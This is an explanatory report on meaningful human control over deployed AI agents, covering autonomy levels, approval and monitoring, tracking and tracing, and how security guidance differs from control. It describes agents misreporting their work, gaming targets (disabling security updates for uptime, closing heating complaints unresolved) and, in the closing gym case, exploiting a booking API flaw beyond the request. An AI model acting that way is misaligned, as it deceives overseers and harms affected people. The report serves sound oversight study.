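# Meaningful Human Control and Participation in Deployed AI Agents

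## What AI agents are and how people supervise them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. A chatbot replies to a question with text, and a person then decides what to do about it. An agent given the same question might search a database, email a supplier and pay an invoice before anyone checks its work. Many earlier software agents followed fixed rules. Most of the agents that companies are now adopting run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, so they can work from a goal written in ordinary language.

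In this report, the deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to use, whether or not it also built the agent. An overseer is a person charged with watching, approving, correcting or stopping the agent. An affected person is someone who neither runs nor instructs the agent but is affected by its actions. Meaningful human control means, roughly, that the agent's behaviour responds to human reasons and can be traced to people who can take responsibility for it. Whether these people have such control depends a good deal on how agents work.

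Agents are already common in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation had moved past pilots and was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. These figures are self-reported, and a company can count as scaling agents even if it does so in only one function.

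### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations deploying agents, lists the parts of an agent. The model reads text and produces text, including plans. Instructions, written in plain language, set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools connect the model to other systems, so it can write to a file, search the web or make a payment. Three main kinds of control restrict all this: access controls limit what the agent can see or change, guardrails check its behaviour for signs of trouble, and human approvals make it wait until a person approves. Logs record what happened.

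The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request that names the tool and the inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". A deployer can put a control in the scaffolding, where the software enforces it, or in the instructions, where it works only if the model follows them. IMDA recommends building human approvals into the scaffolding where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a control that is only in its instructions.

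For example, a landlord with a few hundred flats might use an agent to handle repair requests. On a Sunday evening, a tenant writes that the kitchen tap is leaking into the cupboard below. The landlord's instructions tell the agent to sort requests by urgency, book contractors from an approved list and keep tenants informed. The scaffolding passes these instructions and the tenant's message to the model, which writes a short plan.

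The agent starts by looking up the flat. An access control lets it read the tenant's address and phone number but not the rent account. It then searches its memory and finds a note that a plumber replaced the washer on the same tap in March, so the model revises its plan and asks a plumber to quote for a new tap. The plumber quotes £240. The landlord requires approval for bookings over £200, so the scaffolding pauses the agent and messages the property manager, who approves the booking on her phone. The agent books the plumber for Monday morning and drafts a message to the tenant. A guardrail scans the draft for other tenants' personal details, finds none, and lets the agent send it.

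The agent took five actions (two lookups, a quote, a booking and a message), and a person considered only one of them in advance. She saw a price and a plumber's name. The note from March and the model's interpretation of it are in the log, but she would have to look for them.

### Action space and autonomy

A deployer can set an agent's action space and its autonomy separately, so describing agents only as more or less powerful conflates the two. The action space is everything the agent is technically able and permitted to do, and it depends mainly on the agent's tools and the permissions attached to them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides how to reach its goal without human input. It depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how often a person steps in.

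*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Its action space is tiny, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background, doing calculations that nobody supervises. The reverse case is an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. IMDA similarly compares a programming agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change anything, with one that can browse the web and modify files, but needs a person's approval at each step.

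In IMDA's scheme, the scope of an agent's actions affects how bad an error could be, and its autonomy affects how likely an error is. If the landlord's agent could no longer book contractors, that would limit the damage from a misread message. Requiring approval for each booking would still let the agent book contractors but would make a bad booking less likely, provided the person approving pays attention.

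An agent's action space, the set of actions it can take, is not always easy to define. Some agents operate a computer and browser directly by scrolling, clicking and typing, so they can do whatever a person could do at the same screen. Nobody can list every action available to such an agent, although that would be possible for an agent with four tools.

Autonomy is the more flexible of the two, and Feng and colleagues argue that developers should treat it as a deliberate design decision. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action. On this view, people do not have to supervise agents less just because models improve.

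### Four degrees of human involvement

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. IMDA adapts these into four degrees, leaving out the consultant, who gives the agent feedback and direction but may be unable to take over its work. The table applies these four degrees to the invented landlord's agent.

| Degree | When the agent must wait for a person | The landlord's agent (invented) |
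|---|---|---|
| The person operates | Before every action | The property manager approves each lookup, quote, booking and message |
| The person collaborates | Before significant steps, such as a payment or a change to a database; the person can also pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent looks things up unaided but waits before each booking; the manager can step in and ring the plumber herself |
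| The person approves | Only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | The agent books repairs up to £200 and asks about anything dearer |
| The person observes | Never, though someone may audit its actions later | The agent books every repair at any price; the manager reads the log on Fridays |

The two schemes use the same terms but define them somewhat differently, mostly at the two ends of the scale. For Feng and colleagues, an operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, as a programmer does with a tool that suggests the next line of code. In IMDA's version, the agent proposes and the operator reviews. A property manager who approves forty proposals a day is an operator in IMDA's sense, but she is hardly planning the work. At the other end, Feng and colleagues' observer can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other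 means of influence. IMDA's description of the same role mentions only a possible audit afterwards. A deployer who reports that "a human observes" the agent should therefore also say whether that human can stop it.

A single deployment can combine different degrees of human involvement. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, handles its internal IT requests. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent proposes a fix and the employee who raised the ticket confirms or challenges it, without an engineer. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%. The degree of involvement doesn't show whether the person involved is able to judge the agent's work. An employee can easily tell whether a password reset worked, but would be a poor judge of a change to the accounting system.

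### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" is the most common term for human supervision of AI agents, but it is imprecise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define it broadly as people actively taking part in a system's operation by giving feedback, checking output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace it to three fields that involved humans for different aims. In aviation the aim was to prevent unintended harm, in debates over autonomous weapons it was to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning it was to supply data for further training.

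For agents, it is more useful to define "human in the loop" more narrowly. *Not all humans in the loop are equal*, from the marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec, says a human is in the loop when the agent must pause until the person decides, and on the loop when the agent keeps running while the person monitors it and can intervene. *Classifying human-AI agent interaction*, from the software company Red Hat's blog, adds that people on the loop usually monitor the agent through alerts or dashboards and step in for exceptions.

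In terms of the four degrees, a person who operates the agent is in the loop at every action. A collaborator is in the loop at the significant steps and on the loop in between. An approver is in the loop at the critical steps and on the loop for the rest only if they are actually watching. An observer is on the loop if they follow the work as it happens and can halt it. The landlord's manager who reads the log on Fridays is neither in nor on the loop, because the plumber's visit is already over by then.

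For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from its customers' software. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. I would not assume these figures hold for hospitals or letting agents.

 

Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often reverse a mistake. A Claude model classified the calls from partial context.

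Anthropic also tracked how people's use of Claude Code, its programming agent, changed as they gained experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (unbroken stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Users thus moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which seems reasonable, but they are limited evidence of whether the same users would catch a harmful action. The most common reasons for interrupting mostly concerned getting the job done: users supplied missing technical context or corrections (32%), or found the agent slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

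### Why an agent is harder to supervise than an answer

Someone checking a risk score or a prediction has one output to compare with what they know, but an agent produces a chain of steps, and an early mistake can pass unnoticed into the later ones. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Each order may look sensible to a person who sees only that order.

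Speed makes this worse because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. The amount to review varies a lot by task. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. A person who returns after that long has a lot to reconstruct.

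Much of an agent's work is also hidden from the people supervising it. An agent may contain separate components that plan, execute and evaluate, and information can get lost between them before a person sees any output. Models sometimes call tools that do not exist or misreport what a tool returned. The agent's own explanation may also be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions, and other work in which agents' reports concealed failures. An overseer who reads only the agent's closing summary cannot check whether it is accurate.

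Deployers increasingly run several agents together, whether in sequence, under a supervising agent, or side by side. Each agent may do its own job properly and the combined result can still be bad. In IMDA's example, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that errors can spread from one agent to another, and that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way. Having a second agent check the first is therefore a weaker safeguard when both use the same model.

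A reader can catch a wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent's failure can cause harm before anyone has a chance to intervene. If the landlord's agent sends one tenant's medical details to a plumber, the manager can find the message in the log, but she cannot undo the disclosure. Testing beforehand reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because nobody can list every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take.

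Keeping a person in the loop at every step may work for short, risky tasks, but on longer ones it leads to approval fatigue, where people pay less attention after answering many requests. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. People are already less involved in complex tasks. In Anthropic's sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or hunting for unknown security flaws.

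## When human control counts as meaningful

The property manager who approved hiring the plumber for £240 had seen a price and a name. Whether that amounts to control depends on what control is for. The fullest answers to that question come from a debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input.

### From weapons to civilian AI

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a London campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" while pressing the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, as Wood (2026) recounts in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. Moyes wanted people to control each attack. Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on these weapons, according to Liu and Xu (2025) in *Human-controllable AI*.

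*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for delegates to those talks, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not in substantive control. The same applies to someone who presses "approve" for a software agent without understanding the situation. Roff and Moyes list what strengthens control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting; a person who can act in time; and accountability afterwards.

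Diplomats at the UN talks now speak of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older phrase, "meaningful human control", too political. The older phrase has also spread to civilian fields. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) discusses it in automated driving and healthcare. Human control is a pressing question when a driver hands over part of the driving to the car, but it is hardly in doubt when a surgical robot copies the surgeon's movements.

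### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control" for years without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied one by adapting a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone on a potent drug may not respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person acts through a process that belongs to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and they derive two necessary conditions for control over it.

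Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate people from the system's effects. A system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. They illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A system's good record is therefore not enough to show that it tracks the relevant reasons.

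The definition requires only that the reasons be human. They can belong to designers or legislators as well as to the person at the controls, so a self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its driver interprets that law differently. The reasons also do not have to be good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and gets the unlawful attack she wanted, has meaningful control over the weapon and is therefore culpable.

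Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Nobody has to be watching when the system acts. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of sound decisions at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink before driving.

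Organisations can easily split the two kinds of understanding between people. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Neither group has both kinds of understanding, so no one satisfies the tracing condition. The result is a responsibility gap, in which no person seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible for a harm.

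### One action through both conditions

Suppose a tenant of the invented landlord writes, politely, that her boiler has been off since Friday and that her 84-year-old mother is staying with her. The agent marks the job as routine and books an engineer for Thursday at £95, below the £200 at which it would need approval.

The landlord wants requests sorted by urgency because some faults endanger people. To check whether the agent tracks that reason, the manager reruns the request on a test copy, changing one thing at a time. When she removes the mention of the mother, the booking stays on Thursday. When she restores it and rewrites the message in capitals with three exclamation marks, the agent books an engineer for that night. The agent has been sorting by tone, as the classifier sorted by snow. The original booking therefore fails tracking, and it would have failed even if the engineer had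 happened to be free on the first evening. The manager should also change the reason itself, for instance by adding an instruction that heating comes first in winter, and check whether the bookings change to match.

The firm that sold the agent and the manager who uses it each have half of what tracing requires. The firm knows that the model tends to infer urgency from tone, but assumes that its customers test for this. The manager knows that tenants will rightly blame her for a cold flat, but believes that the agent looks for danger.

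This failure would be easy to fix, since an afternoon of such reruns would give the manager the understanding she lacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers, in turn, have a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult.

### Whose reasons an agent should track

A manager who looked closely at the boiler booking could see what was wrong with it, but often a problem appears only across many actions, each of which is fine on its own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical secretary agent that sorts messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings for the head of a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week,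 though, it disproportionately turns away students seeking supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group is committed to mentoring and would object to this pattern, but couldn't detect it from any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues distinguish between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons bear on the immediate action, as when an agent declines a meeting because the hour is already booked. Distal reasons are the plans, values and commitments behind many actions. An agent can respond correctly to every proximal reason and still miss the distal ones. Requiring a person to approve every action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing patterns of actions later comes too late to prevent some harms.

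Tracking therefore depends on which distal reasons the agent has available and whose they are. Baum and colleagues choose the principal's reasons, meaning those of the person who delegates the work. They add that the agent should track the reasons that really count for her, whether or not they motivate her. If the head of the group privately found students tiresome, an agent that shielded her from them would be following her inclinations, but it would not be under meaningful control.

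Some reasons, such as the badness of suffering, may count for everyone. An agent that tracks such a reason isn't tracking any particular person's reason, so tracking no longer helps to show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that a reason can belong to a person through her roles, even if its deepest justification is universal. The head of the group has a duty to mentor because she supervises these students, and a duty of confidentiality because she is a member of her institution.

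That answer works better for a professor than for a landlord, because people disagree more about what a landlord owes beyond the law. Baum and colleagues accept that reasonable principals will differ, and they want affected people to be able to challenge the result. They also concede that people need recognised standing and resources to do so, which their account cannot provide.

Even when people agree on the relevant reasons, those reasons may not settle what to do. For example, if two households lose their heating on the same night and only one engineer is free, the reasons may not settle which household to help first. Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that this underdetermination makes both tracking and tracing harder to achieve.

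### Control before the action

If distal reasons have to be in place before an agent starts work, much of the control has to be exercised before then too. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. A manager who delegates to a human assistant also sets goals in advance, but can leave much unsaid. The assistant learns the rest through training and conversation, and the manager can ask whether the assistant understands why something matters. AI agents offer no reliable equivalent, so the principal has to write more down.

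She writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the boundaries on what it may do, the considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the triggers for handing a decision to a person. The invented landlord's agenda might say that the agent exists to get repairs done, starting with dangerous faults; that it may book only approved contractors; that keeping a frail tenant warm matters more than getting a cheaper slot; and that it must refer any mention of gas to the manager at once.

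Nobody can write a complete agenda. The principal drafts one, lets the agent run, inspects what it did over many actions, and revises. She often learns something about her own commitments this way. The head of the research group may not think to write down that students come before journalists until she sees a week in which the agent did not put students first. The agenda works only if the agent follows it, so Baum and colleagues back it with training, restrictions built into the agent, and monitors outside it.

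Anticipatory oversight also changes tracing. After a harm, the better test is whether the principal's agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she checked the agent's work often enough for the risk. Whether she foresaw the particular message that caused the harm matters less.

This is the most useful account of control over agents so far, but it has major limits, several of which Baum and colleagues acknowledge. An organisation can produce agendas and inspection records just for show. Their analysis of responsibility covers one person supervising one or more agents, but not yet cases where the principal is an institution, as most deployers are. They also judge that deployed agents do not currently meet the technical requirements in any demanding sense, and conclude that high-risk uses should wait.

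### Four ways to fail with an approval button

Some decisions will still reach a person however good the agenda is, and tracing alone does not ensure that this person can oversee them effectively. A designer in another country may satisfy tracing while the overseer on duty can do nothing. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list four things the overseer needs: causal power (an action that would avert the harm is available), epistemic access (they know about the danger and the action), self-control (they can carry the action through) and fitting intentions (they want to do so).

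The property manager could have an approval button and still fail any one of these conditions. She lacks causal power if the agent has already confirmed the plumber and her refusal is only logged. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and give as examples a stop button that does not work and a setting in which the overseer's actions are ignored by default.

She lacks epistemic access if her phone does not show the note about the earlier repair to the same tap. She needs to know only enough to judge this booking.

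Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Circumstances can remove that ability. Watching a fleet of self-driving cars may be so uneventful that any normal person's mind wanders, and the manager may have lost that ability by the fortieth request of the day.

Her intentions may not fit the role if her bonus depends on keeping repair costs down. She might then use her power, knowledge and attention to refuse a repair the tenant needs. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must invite only the strongest candidates and guard against unfair selection. Procedures can distort judgement too. An overseer who has to file a report after every refusal may approve things they should refuse.

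According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective when they also have fitting intentions. If they are right, a company cannot make someone responsible just by giving them a button to press. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that overseers sense this. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These are perceptions, so they do not show how well either group would have prevented a crash.

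Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that designing oversight jobs to be motivating and satisfying makes overseers more likely to have appropriate intentions, although designers may not be able to stop an overseer who means harm.

### Is the idea too vague to apply?

Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous, and that no definition is universally accepted. Calvert supports the idea but acknowledges that it does not yet give engineers enough explicit guidance.

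Defenders of the concept partly accept that it is vague. Roff and Moyes say that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs a collective definition. Sterz and colleagues even call the vagueness in their own conditions essential. One detailed rule would not suit every system, since a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation. The details can also be worked out for specific fields. Calvert, for example, describes a scoring method for automated vehicles that rates how far each person connected with the system can exert meaningful control.

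With these replies, the concept remains viable, but somebody still has to specify which reasons are "relevant" and what knowledge is "sufficient" for each deployment. If a company announces that its agent is under meaningful human control but does not say which reasons it tracks or who understands it, nobody can check the claim.

### Can control make outcomes worse?

Companies often adopt AI because it does some task better than people do, so it seems perverse to put those same people in charge of correcting it. Sterz and colleagues take this objection seriously, citing evidence that people sometimes override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. They also report critics' complaint that there is little evidence that people and systems reliably make better decisions together than either would alone.

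People have also caught errors by automated systems, so the record is mixed. The results depend partly on how people and systems divide the work. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, a classifier proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system proceeds alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, this method makes the joint decisions more accurate.

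The objection is strong against a policy of frequent human intervention but weaker against tracking and tracing, since neither condition requires anyone to intervene in a system that is working well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would still say that a system that fails to track human reasons is not under meaningful control, however efficient it is. Meeting their condition will sometimes mean giving up a real gain in performance. But somebody has to choose how to measure performance. The landlord's agent might fill contractors' diaries more cheaply than any human could and still leave an 84-year-old in the cold until Thursday.

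### Does tracking demand too much?

Wood thinks it does, and offers a thermostat as a counterexample. Its owner sets the office to 72°F. A colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous is coming to a meeting, which is a moral reason to warm the room, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. Wood maintains that the owner still controls the thermostat and has simply forgotten the colleague. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it with gross negligence. On this view, a failure to respond to moral reasons can show that someone misused control without showing that they lacked it.

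Wood also rejects the demand that a person control each attack as it happens, calling it a "ban in disguise". This demand would rule out missile defences that few people object to and that have to act faster than anyone could approve each attack. Limits set beforehand can be enough to give users control of a weapon they cannot recall. If an anti-tank weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, its users can keep it away from building sites, send it out at night, make it switch itself off after an hour and require several sensors to agree before it fires.

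The disagreement is smaller than Wood suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also deny that someone must decide at the moment of each attack. They count the human operators as part of the system, so an owner who can turn up the heat is part of what responds to the colleague's needs. In Wood's harder version, the owner can change the setting only in the early morning, so by the afternoon nothing can respond. It matters little whether we say the owner has lost control or misused it earlier, because either way the colleague is cold and the owner is at fault.

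Wood's argument requires limits that narrow the possible outcomes until the user can reasonably foresee them, and it excludes systems that keep learning in the field. An AI agent that works through a web browser and keeps notes from earlier jobs is much harder to confine in this way. Limits also don't set priorities. The landlord's agent could stay within its price cap and contractor list on every booking and still always make polite tenants wait longest. Wood could call that negligent control, which would at least keep the landlord responsible. A landlord who wants to prevent the pattern has to give the agent reasons as well as limits, and then check that it follows them.

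Wood's most valuable point for deployers is the distinction between "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has already decided, and "will-offloading" systems, which make recommendations that the person goes along with. Wood's main example is military software that recommends targets. A soldier may formally make every choice and still control nothing, because the judgement came from the machine. Wood allows that design and training can prevent this. Still, an approver who accepts whatever an agent proposes may have less control than a manager who sets tight limits and leaves the agent unsupervised, so the number of approvals in a log is poor evidence of control.

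### A test for a deployment

A deployer or someone judging a deployment can turn these conditions into five questions. It helps to ask them about one real action from the log, because they are too easy to answer in general terms.

1. Which reasons should have decided this action, and whose are they? Write them down, including the reasons of the people it affected.
2. Would the agent have acted differently if those reasons or the important facts had been different, and the same if only trivial details had changed? Rerun the case safely and find out.
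3. Who, by name, understands what the agent can do and where it fails, and also knows that they will have to answer for it? Two people with half each do not count.
4. What priorities and limits did that person set before the agent started, and when did they last revise them after looking at many actions together?
5. If someone approved the action, could a refusal have changed the outcome? Did that person see enough to judge, have the time and attention to do so, and have no reward for saying yes regardless?

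An agent is not under meaningful human control if nobody can state the reasons or name the person, no matter how many approvals the log contains. The other answers are matters of degree, and they need to be better where the agent could do more harm.

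## How security risk management differs from human control

Security-focused risk management treats an agent mainly as a source of compromise, misuse or malfunction, which the deployer should prevent, contain and recover from. A security team could inspect an agent, find nothing wrong with it, and still be unable to answer the five questions above. Officials who write guidance on agents need both this approach and meaningful human control, and they tend to mix the two.

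### Two official guides

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the clearest example of the security approach. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this 2026 guidance for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Its co-authors were five other cybersecurity agencies, two from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies see agents as fundamentally IT systems, so they think organisations should manage the risks within their existing cybersecurity frameworks.

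The agencies sort the risks into five classes. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. Design and configuration risks come from careless set-up, for example when software checks a permission once at start-up and never again. Behaviour risks arise when agents act in unexpected or harmful ways, whether or not someone has manipulated them. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, which can allow one fault to spread. Accountability risks arise because long chains of agents and unwieldy logs make it hard to trace what caused an action.

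Each class comes with a scenario. In the privilege risk scenario, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the logs look normal. The scenarios for design and behaviour risks also involve attackers, and in the structural one an agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool. Only the accountability scenario has no attacker. In it, several agents handle a payment or a record between them, the result is wrong, and nobody can tell which step caused it.

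IMDA organises its framework around four things a deployer should do: assess and limit the risks before starting, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users take responsibility for how they use the agent. IMDA revised the text in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. It wants organisations to adopt agents with more confidence, while the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious. They advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, and putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

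The two guides also differ in the harms they consider. IMDA lists mistaken actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. An agent that favours certain suppliers or job applicants may be acting within its permissions, so unfairness doesn't clearly fit any of the six agencies' classes of risk. The agencies mention bias in passing, for instance as one of several unusual patterns to monitor.

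Still, both guides mix the two approaches. IMDA borrows heavily from security. It wants each agent to have its own verifiable identity and only the access its task needs. It also recommends threat modelling (working out the steps an attacker might take) and taint tracing (following untrusted data through the system). Even its basic method is risk management, in which the deployer estimates how likely and severe each harm is, reduces the risks it can, and decides whether it can tolerate the rest.

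Security guidance also borrows from human control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that people monitor agents live, interrupt them, approve high-impact actions and audit the results. They insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs a person's approval. They also warn of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots, which is a failure of tracking as well as a security problem.

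The guides give people somewhat different jobs. The agencies describe human review as a control that keeps a system safe and secure, so the reviewer is one safeguard among many. IMDA also wants the reviewer to be a safeguard, but it starts from the principle that the organisation and its overseers remain accountable for what the agent does. The table separates the two approaches more sharply than the guides do.

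| | Security risk management | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Systems, data, money and services | People's ability to direct the agent by their own reasons and to answer for the results |
| What counts as failure | A breach, misuse or malfunction, or damage that spreads | Behaviour that ignores the relevant reasons or that nobody can answer for, even if every system works |
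| Whose interests count | Mainly the organisation's, and those of people who depend on its data and services | Those of the people whose reasons the agent should track, and of anyone to whom they owe a duty |
| What the human is for | To catch errors and attacks that other safeguards miss | To set the agent's purposes, correct it and take responsibility |
| What shows success | Few incidents, quick containment and tested recovery | The agent acts differently when the reasons change, and a named person understands it and can alter the outcome |

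### The repair agent, secure but out of control

Suppose the invented landlord has grown into a housing company with about 40,000 homes, and the same agent handles repairs for all of them. On a typical winter day, it deals with 400 requests and takes 1,200 actions, not counting lookups. Most are routine, such as acknowledging a message or booking an ordinary visit. But 120 are consequential, meaning they could seriously harm someone or would be hard to undo. These include refusing a repair, closing a heating complaint without a visit, and paying a contractor's bill. Four overseers share supervision of the agent.

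Twelve of the day's actions are wrong, and nine of those are consequential. The company could truthfully report that the agent gets 99% of its actions right, but that would leave out its error rate of 7.5% on consequential actions, compared with about 0.3% on the rest.

The company set a four-hour target for closing heating complaints because slow repairs had become an embarrassment. The agent meets the target by sending the tenant instructions for resetting the boiler, waiting an hour, and closing the complaint if nobody replies. Some tenants follow the instructions and their heating comes back. Others miss the message because they are at work, or are elderly and not checking a phone. Seven of the nine consequential errors are complaints that the agent closed this way while the heating was still off.

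A security inspector would find little to object to. The agent logged in with valid credentials, and the company had given it permission to message tenants and close complaints. No data leaked, and the logs are complete. Part of the problem is that access control checks one request at a time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that it cannot evaluate a series of permitted actions that add up to something nobody authorised. Its example is a data theft carried out through harmless-looking steps. At the housing company, the result is that tenants who don't answer within an hour don't get an engineer, a policy that nobody adopted.

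The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checks that go beyond access control, but two of the most relevant would miss this. Comparing the agent's current objectives with the approved ones would show no drift, because the agent is pursuing exactly the objective that the company approved. Looking for departures from normal behaviour would also find nothing, because the agent has closed complaints this way since its first week.

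The agencies' warning about specification gaming applies here, but to act on it, a manager has to know what the target was for and check whether the flats behind the closed complaints are warm. A better firewall would not help with this. In Baum and colleagues' terms, the agent responds to a proximal reason, the four-hour target, and misses the distal one, which is that people need heating in winter.

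### The repair agent, supervised but insecure

The company fixes the heating problem and sends every consequential action to an overseer. Each of the four overseers now reviews 30 actions a day, has enough time, and knows the repair business well. Then a thief sends new bank details for a regular plumbing contractor, using an address one letter different from the contractor's. The agent updates its records. On Friday it proposes to pay the contractor £6,200 for 31 finished jobs. The overseer checks the jobs against the tenants' confirmations, finds that the plumber did them all, and approves the payment, which goes to the thief's account.

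The overseer checked the right things, and the agent was acting for a good reason, since contractors should be paid. But the approval request showed the contractor's name and left out the change of account. She could not have learned of the change by reading the request more carefully, so she lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

The remedies come from ordinary security practice. The company could block the agent from editing bank details and have someone confirm any change by calling the number already on file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise designing agents to consider how far they can trust each source of information, whereas this agent treated an unverified email as if it were the company's own record.

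The theft is a failure of control as well as security, because the payment served a thief's purposes. An agent that outsiders can redirect can't reliably track anyone's reasons. Security is therefore necessary for meaningful human control, but the heating complaints show it is not sufficient.

### The gym waiting list

Security risk management and human control lead to different views of an Australian case that ABC News reported in August 2026. Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, was testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, running on Anthropic's Claude. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), he asked the agent to book a popular gym class. The agent soon reported that it could reserve places weeks before booking normally opened. It had found a weakness in the booking service's API, the interface other software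 uses to communicate with the service.

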